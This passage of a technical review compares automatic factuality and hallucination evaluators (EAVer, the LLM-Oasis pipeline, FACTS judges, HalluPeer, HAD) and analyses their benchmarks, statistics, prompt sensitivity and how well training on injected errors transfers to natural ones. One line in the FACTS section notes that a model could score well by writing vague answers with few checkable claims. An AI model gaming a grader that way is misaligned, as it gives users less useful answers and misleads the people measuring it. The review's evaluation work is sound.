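| EAVer (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.8 | 72.4 | 40.9 | 66.5 | 58.5 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

Training more than halved Qwen3-8B's false support rate on both benchmarks, and the trained model had the highest macro-F1 on each. It also used about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore. The same transcripts can produce a much less strict evaluator when the starting model is different. The Llama version still accepted 58.5% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench.

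The VeriFastScore columns call for caution because VeriScore made the labels. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore again, it accepted 55.5% of the claims it had earlier labeled unsupported. A different underlying model and new search results could explain much of this. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them. If a third of the Unsupported labels are wrong, as their audit suggests, even a perfect evaluator would have a false support rate of about 35%.

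The results on FaStFact-Bench are more informative because its labels come from humans. EAVer beat Claude Opus 4.8 there by only 1.8 points of macro-F1, and the paper reports averages of three runs without their spread. Opus worked without search, so the comparison doesn't show which model would do better if both could search.

The false support rate also leaves out some failures. A program matches each extracted claim to a human-labelled one by how similar their wording is, and only matched claims count towards the rate. If EAVer fails to extract a false claim, the rate doesn't change, even though the passage would pass just as if EAVer had accepted the claim.

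### What each part of EAVer contributes

The researchers also removed one part of EAVer at a time and tested the Qwen3-8B version on FaStFact-Bench:

| Version | Macro-F1 | False support rate | Tokens per transcript | Searches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAVer | 74.1% | 35.9% | 2,474 | 4.10 |
| Without grouping | 71.8% | 39.4% | 4,821 | 6.35 |
| Without confidence routing | 72.2% | 36.1% | 4,058 | 7.65 |
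| Without memo reuse | 72.4% | 40.3% | 4,260 | 5.72 |

Grouping and confidence routing each add about two points of macro-F1, but they improve efficiency more. Grouping halves the length of the transcript. Without confidence routing, the model searched almost twice as often and was slightly less accurate.

EAVer's confidence levels are a poor guide to its accuracy. On the VeriFastScore data, it correctly labeled 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make searches more precise, while medium-confidence claims concern familiar subjects with easily confused details. For example, the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 is easy to get wrong because he received the 1921 prize that year. EAVer checks many high-confidence claims without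 any search, even though it gets about 15% of all high-confidence claims wrong.

### Evaluators that return only a verdict

VeriFastScore and EAVer still output lists of claims, so both can omit or misstate a claim just as a separate extractor can. Their lists are also awkward to turn into a passage verdict. In one part of the VeriFastScore data, responses average 16 claims, and VeriScore marked 32% of the claims unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred independently, only 0.68^16, or 0.2%, of responses would have none, so a rule that one unsupported claim makes a passage False would label nearly every passage False. Some of the claims marked unsupported are also true, but the search found no evidence for them.

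A model could instead learn to judge the text directly. Rajendhran and colleagues tried a version of this, training a model to return only a factuality score for each response. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data but 45% on the test data, and they abandoned it. One reason may be that the model got too little feedback, since the 8,900 training responses have only one score each but contain about 160,000 labelled claims. LLM-Oasis has about 162,000 labelled passages, so a model trained on it to give only a verdict for each passage would have far more examples.

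*Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) introduces HaluCheck, a set of small Llama models that judge an answer against a supplied context and return a single verdict. The paper used preference training, starting with obvious hallucinations and moving to subtler ones. The 3B model's accuracy was 78% on MedHallu and 77% on HaluEval, its two training sources. It averaged 59% on three other question-answering datasets, up from 55% before training. Most of MedHallu's false answers can be identified from surface features, so HaluCheck may have learned partly from writing style.

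*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also judges a whole response at once, but it does so by prompting an ordinary Qwen3-32B. The judge compares the response with retrieved documents, and the model being trained receives a reward of 0 if there is any contradiction and 1 if there is none. This was two to four times as fast as a reward based on VeriScore, and it cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. However, a made-up claim that the documents never mention goes unpenalized, as in the LLM-Oasis pipeline.

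Where an error appears can affect whether a whole-text judge notices it. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) inserted false statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put similar true statements at the same points in matched copies. GPT-4o preferred the true copy less often as the text grew longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A trained classifier handled length better but did best on errors near the end. It was trained on general human preferences, so a classifier trained on factuality might behave differently.

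### What each design can explain

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) argues that an auditor needs to trace each claim to evidence, not just see that an answer was flagged. Two other designs partly meet this need. *RAGognizer* (2026) scores every token and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole response, so a user can see which words caused it to be flagged. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a verdict and a written explanation, but checks only one claim against one document.

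| Design | What it returns | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Oasis pipeline | Claims and verdicts | The passage that decided each claim, if one did |
| VeriFastScore | Claims and verdicts | The pooled snippets, with no link from a claim to its evidence |
| EAVer | Claims, searches, memos and verdicts | The memo and its source, but no evidence for groups judged from memory |
| HaluCheck | One verdict | Only the answer and the supplied context |
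| RAGognizer | A score per token and one for the response | Where the suspicious words are |
| FaithLens | A verdict and an explanation | The stated reason, against the document |

An explanation can be convincing without being the real reason for a verdict. Si and colleagues reward FaithLens when its explanation helps a weaker model choose the correct label, but an explanation that only stated the label could also earn that reward. EAVer's memos are easier to check because they refer to a document. However, the model learned to write them by imitating a teacher model that had the correct answers, so an editor should check the document before changing the text.

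## Testing an evaluator and reading its scores

The LLM-Oasis pipeline scored 69.2% balanced accuracy on the gold set, well above chance, but how good that is depends on how other systems scored and under what conditions. Scirè and colleagues compared the pipeline with GPT-4o and seven open models. When given no evidence, the open models scored between 51% and 62%, depending on the model and prompt.

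### LLM-Oasis results by setting

The table gives balanced accuracy with the simplest prompt, which requests only a label. In the last column, each system judges one claim and receives the passage that shows whether the claim is true.

| System | Parameters | Passage, no evidence | Passage, retrieved evidence | One claim, right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 4B | 54.4% | 56.3% | 70.5% |
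| Falcon3-Mamba | 7B | 55.3% | 51.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral | 7B | 51.2% | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 55.8% | 54.7% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 53.6% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 57.2% | 57.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 59.2% | 58.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 60.8% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Trained pipeline | 1B | – | 69.2% | 93.3% (verifier only) |

Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 to 61.7%, the best result without evidence. Asking for an explanation before the label raised some of the open models' passage scores and lowered others, by at most 3.4 points. On single claims with the right evidence, an explanation helped every model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 reached about 94%, slightly above the trained verifier, whose advantage on that task is therefore its small size (0.4 billion parameters).

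### What separates 93.3% from 69.2%

The verifier scores 24 points lower inside the pipeline, where the all-or-nothing rule, irrelevant passages, and errors in extraction and retrieval all reduce its score. The claims also differ, because the true claims in the single-claim test seem to be only those that GPT-4 went on to falsify, and it was supposed to choose important ones. The pipeline must also accept all the less important claims around them, which the 93.3% does not cover.

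Large models provide a partial check because they need no extractor. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o drops from 89.5% on single claims to 68.0% on passages with evidence, and Llama 3.3 drops from 91.8% to 58.8%. Bad extraction can't explain either fall. A builder could separate the remaining causes in the pipeline with three runs on the same passages:

1. Give the verifier the claims that the linguists approved, each with the source passage, and apply the all-or-nothing rule.
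2. Keep the approved claims but let the retriever find the evidence.
3. Let the extractor supply the claims as well.

The first run would show how much judging many claims lowers the score. The second would add the effect of retrieval, and the third would add the effect of extraction. Scirè and colleagues report only the third run.

### The lean towards "Factual"

With retrieved evidence, every prompted model except Phi-4 labelled far more passages "Factual" than "Not Factual", although about half the passages contained a false claim. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this bias toward "Factual". For example, a hypothetical evaluator that accepts 90% of factual passages and catches 28% of falsified ones scores 59%, the same as one that labels 59% of each kind correctly. But the first accepts 72% of falsified passages, while the second accepts 41%. A report on an evaluator should therefore give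 its accuracy on each kind of passage as well as the average. Untrained models were also lenient in the EAVer tests, where they had high false support rates.

A model can lean toward "Factual" without preferring the word itself. The prompt asks for "Not Factual" if the text has even one inaccuracy, so a model that overlooks the altered claim will answer "Factual". A model might also assign some probability to an error but still answer "Factual" because its threshold for "Not Factual" is too high. To test for this, a builder can record the probability the model gives each label and choose a new cut-off on the silver data. If the lenient evaluator's scores for the two kinds of passage followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would raise its balanced accuracy from 59% to 64%.

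This may make up some of the open models' shortfall without any training, but probably not most of it, since Phi-4 had no such bias and still scored only 57.6%.

### Why evidence helped GPT-4o and few others

Retrieved evidence raised GPT-4o's score by 7.2 points. The largest gain among the seven open models was 1.9 points, for Phi-4-mini, and four of the seven scored lower with evidence than without it.

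The retriever's recall was 95%, so the evidence was usually in the prompt, and Scirè and colleagues conclude that the open models fail to use it. They also checked whether long prompts confuse the models by truncating the input at limits from 2,000 to 18,000 tokens. Most scores hardly changed, but those of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 rose moderately as the limit increased. These results are limited evidence that long prompts don't confuse the models. The average prompt has about 4,000 tokens, so the higher limits leave most prompts unchanged. Raising the limit can also add both useful and irrelevant passages, whose effects could cancel out.

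Llama 3.3's score of 91.8% shows that it can compare a claim with a passage, but it probably can't find the claim and the passage that conflict. Eight claims and 30 passages make 240 possible pairs, and the prompt told the models to reply with the label alone, so they couldn't work through any of the pairs in their replies. Explanations helped every model on single claims, so combining them with evidence might narrow the gap to GPT-4o, but Scirè and colleagues report no run that does this. The pipeline makes its comparisons one at a time, which may be how three small models kept up with a much larger one.

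### How much a 1.2-point lead means

The pipeline beat GPT-4o by 1.2 points. Scirè and colleagues print ±0.4 beside the pipeline's score, but that is the standard deviation over five runs on the same passages. It doesn't reflect how far the score depends on which passages happen to be in the gold set. For an accuracy p on n passages, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

**Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

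With p = 0.69 and n = 2,000, the margin is 2.0 points. With the 1,710 passages that Babelscape lists, it is 2.2. The formula slightly overstates the margin for matched pairs, because an evaluator that gives both passages in a pair the same label always gets exactly one right, so its score varies less by chance. The lead is still well within the margin.

A better comparison uses the fact that both systems judged the same passages. McNemar's test ignores the passages that both got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the pipeline got right and c the number that only GPT-4o got right, the statistic is:

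**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)**

Scirè and colleagues report p = 0.434 for this pair of systems but don't give b and c. On 2,000 passages, counts of 444 and 420 would fit. They differ by 24 passages, which matches the 1.2-point lead, and they give χ² = 23² / 864 ≈ 0.61 and so p = 0.434. If the systems were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 43% of the time.

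With these counts, the 95% interval for the pipeline's lead runs from −1.7 to 4.1 points, so the result doesn't prove the two are equal. Reducing the margin of error to 1.2 points would take a gold set of about 11,500 passages.

The same 24-passage lead would be convincing if the systems rarely disagreed. If they disagreed on only 100 passages, split 62 to 38, p would fall to 0.02. Anyone who publishes an evaluator should therefore release its verdict on each passage so that others can run the test.

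With a split like 444 to 420, the two systems would disagree on 43% of the passages, about as often as if their mistakes were unrelated. When they agreed, they would be right about 83% of the time, so an editor could concentrate on the passages where they disagreed.

The pipeline's lead over the open models is better supported. It is at least 10 points when they all have evidence, and McNemar's test gives p < 0.05 for each model.

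### Whether the comparison is fair

Only the pipeline was trained on LLM-Oasis. Its verifier was trained on tens of thousands of false claims that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt as those in the gold set. In the setting with evidence, GPT-4o and the open models received no examples, although they benefited from the trained retriever.

The result is still useful to someone with a lot of similar text to check, since it shows that a cheap trained pipeline can match GPT-4o on such text. It doesn't show that a pipeline is a better design than a single model. Scirè and colleagues credit both the training data and the division into simpler steps, but none of their experiments separates the two. Replacing the verifier with the ready-made NLI model they used to pick neutral passages would show how much the LLM-Oasis training adds. Training a direct classifier on the matched pairs, which they never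 tried, would test how much the separate steps help.

The comparison is also old. It uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and open models from 2024 and early 2025. A search found no published scores for newer models on this gold set, so it is unclear whether the pipeline still performs comparably. Monperrus (2026) found that frontier models could identify known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93, but the test covered only the author's own biography, so it is a poor guide to performance on subtle errors across Wikipedia.

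### Graded errors: the EURECOM study

A True-or-False test doesn't show whether an evaluator's score falls steadily as a text gets worse. Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, tested this by corrupting correct answers in four rising steps. Their program works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is version A0.
2. A parser marks dates, numbers, objects and other factual phrases, but leaves the subject of each sentence alone. The program then drops any phrase that shares a word with the question.
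3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance. The program keeps the top ones and deals them into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts.
4. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods and leaves the earlier ones in place, which produces versions A1 to A4.

By A4, about 80% of the facts are wrong, according to a summary of the work by Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, one of the researchers.

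In one example, the question is whom the United States won its independence from. A0 dates the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. A1 moves it to August 5, and A2 changes the year to 1781. A3 changes the federal holiday to an unofficial event. A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule, which is the first change that makes the answer wrong. A1 also contradicts itself, because it still places Congress's vote for independence two days earlier, on July 2, so an evaluator could catch the error without knowing any history. The researchers acknowledge that some edits create contradictions and that others leave the meaning intact.

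The blind comparison with expert-written errors covered all five versions of the answers to 20 questions, and 85% of the pairs were ties. The two evaluators could prefer one version, accept both or reject both. Excluding the uncorrupted A0 versions, 82.5% of the remaining 80 pairs counted as ties. On a scale from −1 (expert better) to 1 (program better), the average was 0.125, with a lower confidence bound of 0.025. The researchers had decided in advance that anything above −0.1 would count as no worse than an expert.

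The evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.11). Both accepted both versions in 32 of the 80 pairs, so in about half of the ties they had given different answers. The comparison supports using a program instead of an expert to write graded errors, but the evidence is limited to 20 questions and two people's rather inconsistent judgments.

The main experiment used 500 answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions. Every evaluator received the correct answer as a reference, so none had to search for evidence. Six open models acted as judges, each writing feedback and then a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The other two evaluators were claim pipelines. One was the factual correctness measure in RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, which used GPT-4o-mini to split the texts into claims and compare them. In the other, an open model split the text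 into claims and a DeBERTa NLI model checked them.

| Evaluator | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Prompted judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Prompted judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Prompted judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Prompted judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
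| Claims and NLI | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims and NLI | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

A perfect evaluator would reach −1 on both measures, because its score should fall as the corruption rises. Pearson correlation measures how closely the fall follows a straight line, while Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. Five versions make ten pairs, so an evaluator that ranks nine pairs correctly and one incorrectly has a tau of −0.8.

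Every pipeline tracked the decline better than every judge. Llama 3.3 gives the cleanest comparison because it was the only model used in both roles. Its Pearson correlation was −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 as a claim splitter, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Model size mattered less than method, since Phi-4 matched the much larger Llama judge on Pearson correlation.

The test favors pipelines in two ways, however. First, the program raises the number of false facts at each step, and a pipeline counts false facts. RAGAS's average score falls from 1 to about 0.2, which is the share of facts left unchanged. The judges' scale measures something slightly different. It reserves 2 for answers with "multiple factual inaccuracies", so a judge that gives 2 to both A2 and A3 is following its instructions but fails to separate them. Second, a scale of five whole numbers makes ties more likely than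 a fraction of claims does.

The researchers didn't use reasoning models or leading commercial models as judges. Their correlations also combine all five levels, so they don't show how well each method separates A0 from A1. Separating those two levels is the closest task to LLM-Oasis, where a passage has at most one false claim and the evaluator has to notice it.

### How much the judge's prompt matters

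A prompted judge's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, wanted a factuality judge to supply rewards during the training of a language model at Meta. They tried several prompts on 200 pieces of web text. In one test, each judge read the start of a document and labelled the original continuation, usually written by a person, as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one. The table gives the share labelled definite:

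| Prompt | What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything inconsistent, implausible or that doesn't follow from the opening | 39.5% | 53.0% | 10.8% |
| 2 | False, self-contradictory or implausible statements | 7.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | As 2, but tolerating plausible inventions | 1.5% | 33.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | As 3, but also ignoring style and odd storytelling | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

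GPT-4o flagged definite hallucinations in 79 of the 200 texts with prompt 1 but in only 3 with prompt 3. Much of this difference arises because the prompts define hallucination differently. Prompt 1 penalises a text for going off topic, which has little to do with whether it is true. But the models also differ widely when given the same definition. With prompt 3, GPT-OSS-120B flagged 33% of the texts, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o.

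The ranking of the prompts depends on how the middle label is counted. GPT-4o called 27% of the texts "possible" hallucinations with prompt 3 and 30% with prompt 4. If these count as errors, prompt 4 flags 32% of the texts and prompt 2 only 21%, so prompt 4, which looks more lenient in the table, becomes the stricter of the two. A builder who reduces the three labels to True and False has to decide which one "possible" counts as, and should report that choice with the score.

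Giving the evaluator a reference also changes its verdicts. With prompt 4, GPT-4o labeled 43% of continuations written by a language model as definite hallucinations. When it had the original continuation as a reference, the figure rose to 63%.

Tan and colleagues chose prompt 4 with a reference as a compromise between strict and lenient versions. They judged GPT-4o the most reliable model by reading its output, then measured how often the other models agreed with it. They don't report accuracy against human labels, so the figures show how much verdicts change with the prompt, but not which prompt is right.

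On LLM-Oasis, where the right answers are known, Phi-4-mini scored 84.1% on single claims with the right evidence when it had to explain its answer first. Its score fell to 54.8% when the prompt also included five worked examples. A single result for a prompted model can therefore be a poor estimate of its ability.

### How the FACTS benchmarks choose and combine judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google benchmarks in which automatic judges score other models' answers. The judging method differs between benchmarks, and the overall FACTS Score is the average accuracy across all four.

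FACTS Parametric tests how well models recall facts without a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times against a known answer, and the benchmark averages the grades. The researchers also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, but it ranked the models in the same order, so they kept the single grader. FACTS Search, where models can search the web, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as its only grader.

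FACTS Multimodal tests answers to questions about images. For each question, people listed facts and marked the essential ones. A judge checks whether an answer covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything, and the answer must pass both checks. The coverage check catches omissions, which a True-or-False evaluator would miss. Against human ratings, the judge's macro-F1 was 72.3% for coverage and 78.2% for contradictions.

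FACTS Grounding is the closest of the four to whole-passage evaluation, although it tests faithfulness. A model writes a long answer from a document, and the judge accepts the answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. To choose judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several models and two versions of the prompt with human ratings of 320 answers. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall:

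| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Grounded answers accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 75.9% | 65.3% | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | New | 71.6% | 65.2% | 183 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 79.1% | 61.8% | 234 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Old | 78.4% | 63.4% | 228 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New | 76.9% | 51.3% | 239 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 80.9% | 56.9% | 249 | 10 |

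Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy because it accepted almost every answer. A judge that accepted all 320 answers would have scored 78.8%. Cheng and colleagues therefore ranked the judges by macro-F1 and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with the new prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt was less than half a point behind, and 320 ratings are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

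A slight change to the prompt made GPT-5 much stricter, raising its catches from 19 to 46, but made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, cutting its catches from 23 to 7. A builder who switches to a different judge model therefore has to test the prompt again.

The benchmark averages the percentages of answers that each of its two judges accepts. The judges come from different companies because models tend to rate their own output more highly. Both judges also check whether an answer addresses the user's request, and the benchmark counts it as inaccurate if it doesn't. Otherwise, a model could score well by writing vague answers with few claims that could be wrong.

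Averaging the two judges' scores reduces the influence of either one but doesn't remove errors that both make. On the 320 rated answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77% and GPT-5 64%, for an average of 70%, while people accepted 79%. If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. A 10-point increase in the share of grounded answers would add less than 4 points to the score.

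The highest Grounding score in the paper is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) sees considerable room for progress because every model's overall score was below 70%. On Grounding, judge error may account for some of that apparent room. The 78% ceiling is a rough estimate, because the ratings include only 68 ungrounded answers and the judges may do better on answers from newer models. The published margins of about 2 points appear to cover only the choice of questions, and the uncertainty from the judges is probably larger.

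## Whether evaluators trained on injected errors catch natural ones

The false passages in LLM-Oasis differ from the errors that language models make unprompted. Each has one subtle error, while a real answer may have none or a dozen. GPT-4 chose all the errors, so they reflect one model's habits. The topics come from popular Wikipedia pages, so evidence against each error usually exists. Half the passages in the dataset are false, a much higher share than a good model produces today.

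The types of error also differ. The LLM-Oasis prompt prohibits changes to names, while nearly half of the errors that Mishra and colleagues' annotators found in real chatbot answers concerned entities. Some of these differences could make natural errors easier to catch. An evaluator has five chances to notice an error in a passage that contains five, and a wrong name is often easier to look up than a slightly altered verb.

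### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks into three groups according to how the errors got there:

- **Natural:** a model does an ordinary task, and people look for errors afterwards. In RAGTruth, for example, annotators marked unsupported words in answers that models wrote from retrieved documents.
- **Semi-natural:** the model makes its own errors, but under conditions that make them likely. PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer its questions.
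- **Synthetic:** someone creates the errors on purpose. For HaluEval, a language model wrote hallucinated answers on request. LLM-Oasis also belongs here.

They argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and express this as a formula. For a detector d and a benchmark B:

**S(d; B) = average of μ(predicted label, correct label) over the examples in B**

Here μ is the benchmark's scoring rule. The predicted label depends on the detector and on the threshold or rule that converts its output into the benchmark's labels. A new benchmark can change the examples, the meaning of the labels, the way outputs are converted into labels, and the scoring rule all at once. The LLM-Oasis pipeline, which scored 69.2% on errors injected by GPT-4, could therefore score higher or lower on a chatbot's answers.

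### HalluPeer: from injected errors to real ones

The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in human-written reviews to add errors, such as a wrong number or a made-up comparison. The researchers then trained the same model to detect reviews with claims that the reviewed paper doesn't support.

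The first test varied the model that wrote the errors. On whole NeurIPS reviews, the detector's F1 was 89.8% on errors written by Qwen, 87.8% on Mistral's and 91.7% on Llama's. InFi-Check's trained Llama model lost about 10 points when a different model wrote the errors, but it also had to name the type of error.

They then tested detectors on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews. Two experts had read each review against its paper, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20. The trained models had seen only injected errors, in reviews from a different conference:

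| Detector | Reviews with errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 errors, but the untrained version had already caught 19. The main effect of training was to remove 85 false alarms. After training, the smaller model caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms, which is better evidence that it learned something useful from the injected errors. With only 20 errors, a detector that catches them all could still have a true catch rate as low as 83%.

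The false-alarm rate also rose, from about 13% on the unaltered reviews in the injected test set (calculated from the published scores) to 22.1% on real reviews. One cause may be that the researchers chose unusually reliable reviews for the benchmark, keeping those that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews. They also found that some false alarms came from reviewers repeating exaggerated claims from the paper under review.

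The test is also limited as evidence about language models because its 20 errors, though not planted, occurred in reviews that the paper describes as human-written. They therefore aren't natural errors in the sense used here. Some reviewer mistakes do look much like injected ones. In a separate check of flagged text, for example, one reviewer had written that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Only 11 of the 200 flagged instances in that check were real errors.

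### Base rates and false alarms

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors, so an editor would have to read about 14 flagged reviews for each real error, compared with 58 reviews without the detector. That makes the detector useful for screening, but it raises far too many false alarms to block text automatically.

The share of alarms that are right is called precision. It depends on the base rate π, the share of texts that contain an error:

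**Precision = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)**

The table applies this formula to two evaluators at different base rates. The first has the trained Qwen3-32B's catch rate of 100% and false-alarm rate of 22.1%. The second is the LLM-Oasis pipeline, on the assumption that it is right 69.2% of the time on both factual and falsified passages:

| Share of texts with an error | Precision, trained Qwen3-32B | Precision, LLM-Oasis pipeline |
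|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 82% | 69% |
| 4.4% (GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth) | 17% | 9% |
| 1.7% (the real peer reviews) | 7% | 4% |

Balanced accuracy hides this problem because it gives equal weight to text with errors and text without them. The trained Qwen3-32B has a balanced accuracy of 89% on the real reviews, even though 93% of its alarms are wrong.

Base rates of error also vary greatly between the models that write the text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports errors in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's in RAGTruth's question-answering data. If an evaluator's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false as the models it checks improve.

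### Where training helps less

Several results suggest that detectors learn features of injected errors that natural errors lack. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without fine-tuning. The tests included HaluEval, RAGTruth and the paper's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which contains natural errors in document-based answers.

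F1 depends on the base rate, which was 50% in HaluEval but about 18% in the RAGTruth test and 35% in TRIVIA+. The table therefore adds estimates of what each F1 would be if half the answers contained errors, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

| Benchmark | Errors | Fine-tuned model: published F1 | Fine-tuned model: F1 at 50% | Judge: published F1 | Judge: F1 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
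| HaluEval | Synthetic | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.671 | 0.78 | 0.617 | 0.83 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.75 | 0.694 | 0.78 |

At equal base rates, the judge does about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's synthetic ones. The near-perfect score on HaluEval appears only after training. The most likely explanation is that HaluEval's hallucinated answers share features that a model can learn to recognise, which fits the differences in wording that Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured.

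The estimates are approximate, because the researchers chose the fine-tuned model's threshold to suit each benchmark's actual base rate. TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents than HaluEval, but length can't explain the whole gap, since the fine-tuned model's F1 was only 0.725 on documents under 1,000 characters. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't test transfer directly. They left training on one benchmark and testing on another to future work.

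Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, did test across datasets. They had GPT-4o inject errors of 11 types into correct answers, summaries, stories and other texts, and trained models on about 90,000 examples, two thirds of them with an error. Their 14-billion-parameter model comes in two versions, one that names the error type and one that only reports whether there is an error. All scores are accuracy except those for FaithBench, a set of summaries by recent models, which are balanced accuracy:

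| Test | Errors | HAD, with types | HAD, yes or no | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest (their own) | Synthetic | 89.1% | 87.8% | 63.1% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Synthetic | 82.3% | 82.2% | 73.6% |
| HaluEval, question answering | Synthetic | 86.7% | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| HaluEval, summaries | Synthetic | 81.4% | 84.6% | 71.4% |
| HaluEval, general requests | Natural | 79.9% | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| FaithBench | Natural | 51.9% | 57.7% | 56.3% |

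The trained models beat GPT-4o on every synthetic test, including three whose errors came from a different source than the training data. On the two natural tests that lead disappears, except for a 1.4-point advantage for the yes-or-no version on FaithBench. FaithBench is hard for every system tested, so low scores there don't by themselves show that transfer failed. The change relative to GPT-4o is stronger evidence, because both judged the same texts.

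Xu and colleagues report more false positives on the general requests, which have more varied tasks and real model responses. Training on two erroneous examples for every correct one may have contributed to these false positives. Xu and colleagues also point out that their models look for one erroneous phrase per text, while real outputs may contain several.

*HalluGen* (2025) also found that detection was worse on real errors than on synthetic ones in restored medical-style images, though image results are a weaker guide to text. A detector trained only on synthetic errors had an AUC-ROC of 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of synthetic error and 0.73 on real restorations, which is still well above chance.

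### The argument from machine translation

Translation researchers met this problem earlier. In their field, a hallucination is output detached from the source sentence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) separates natural hallucinations from those that researchers provoke by slightly altering the source, for instance with misspellings, and notes that natural ones are rare and hard to study. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) searched for a small number of natural hallucinations among many ordinary translations.

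According to *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), that earlier work argues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from those translation systems make. In one natural hallucination, the translation repeats itself: "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." An editor told to inject a plausible error would be very unlikely to write that. The argument applies less directly to factuality, where natural errors are often fluent and plausible too. But Ma and colleagues also found that the human-written errors in BUMP differ from those models make.

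Obeysekara and Jayatilleke nevertheless trained their own detector on injected errors, because no labelled natural errors existed for translation from Sinhala to English. They altered correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, reversing meanings and making similar edits. The detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.970 on new examples. Its AUC-ROC fell to 0.507 when they removed the Sinhala source at test time, so the detector does compare the translation with its source.

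But a second detector, trained without the source from the start, reached 0.850. The injected errors therefore leave strong clues in the English alone, and a builder can't assume that a detector with access to evidence won't use them.

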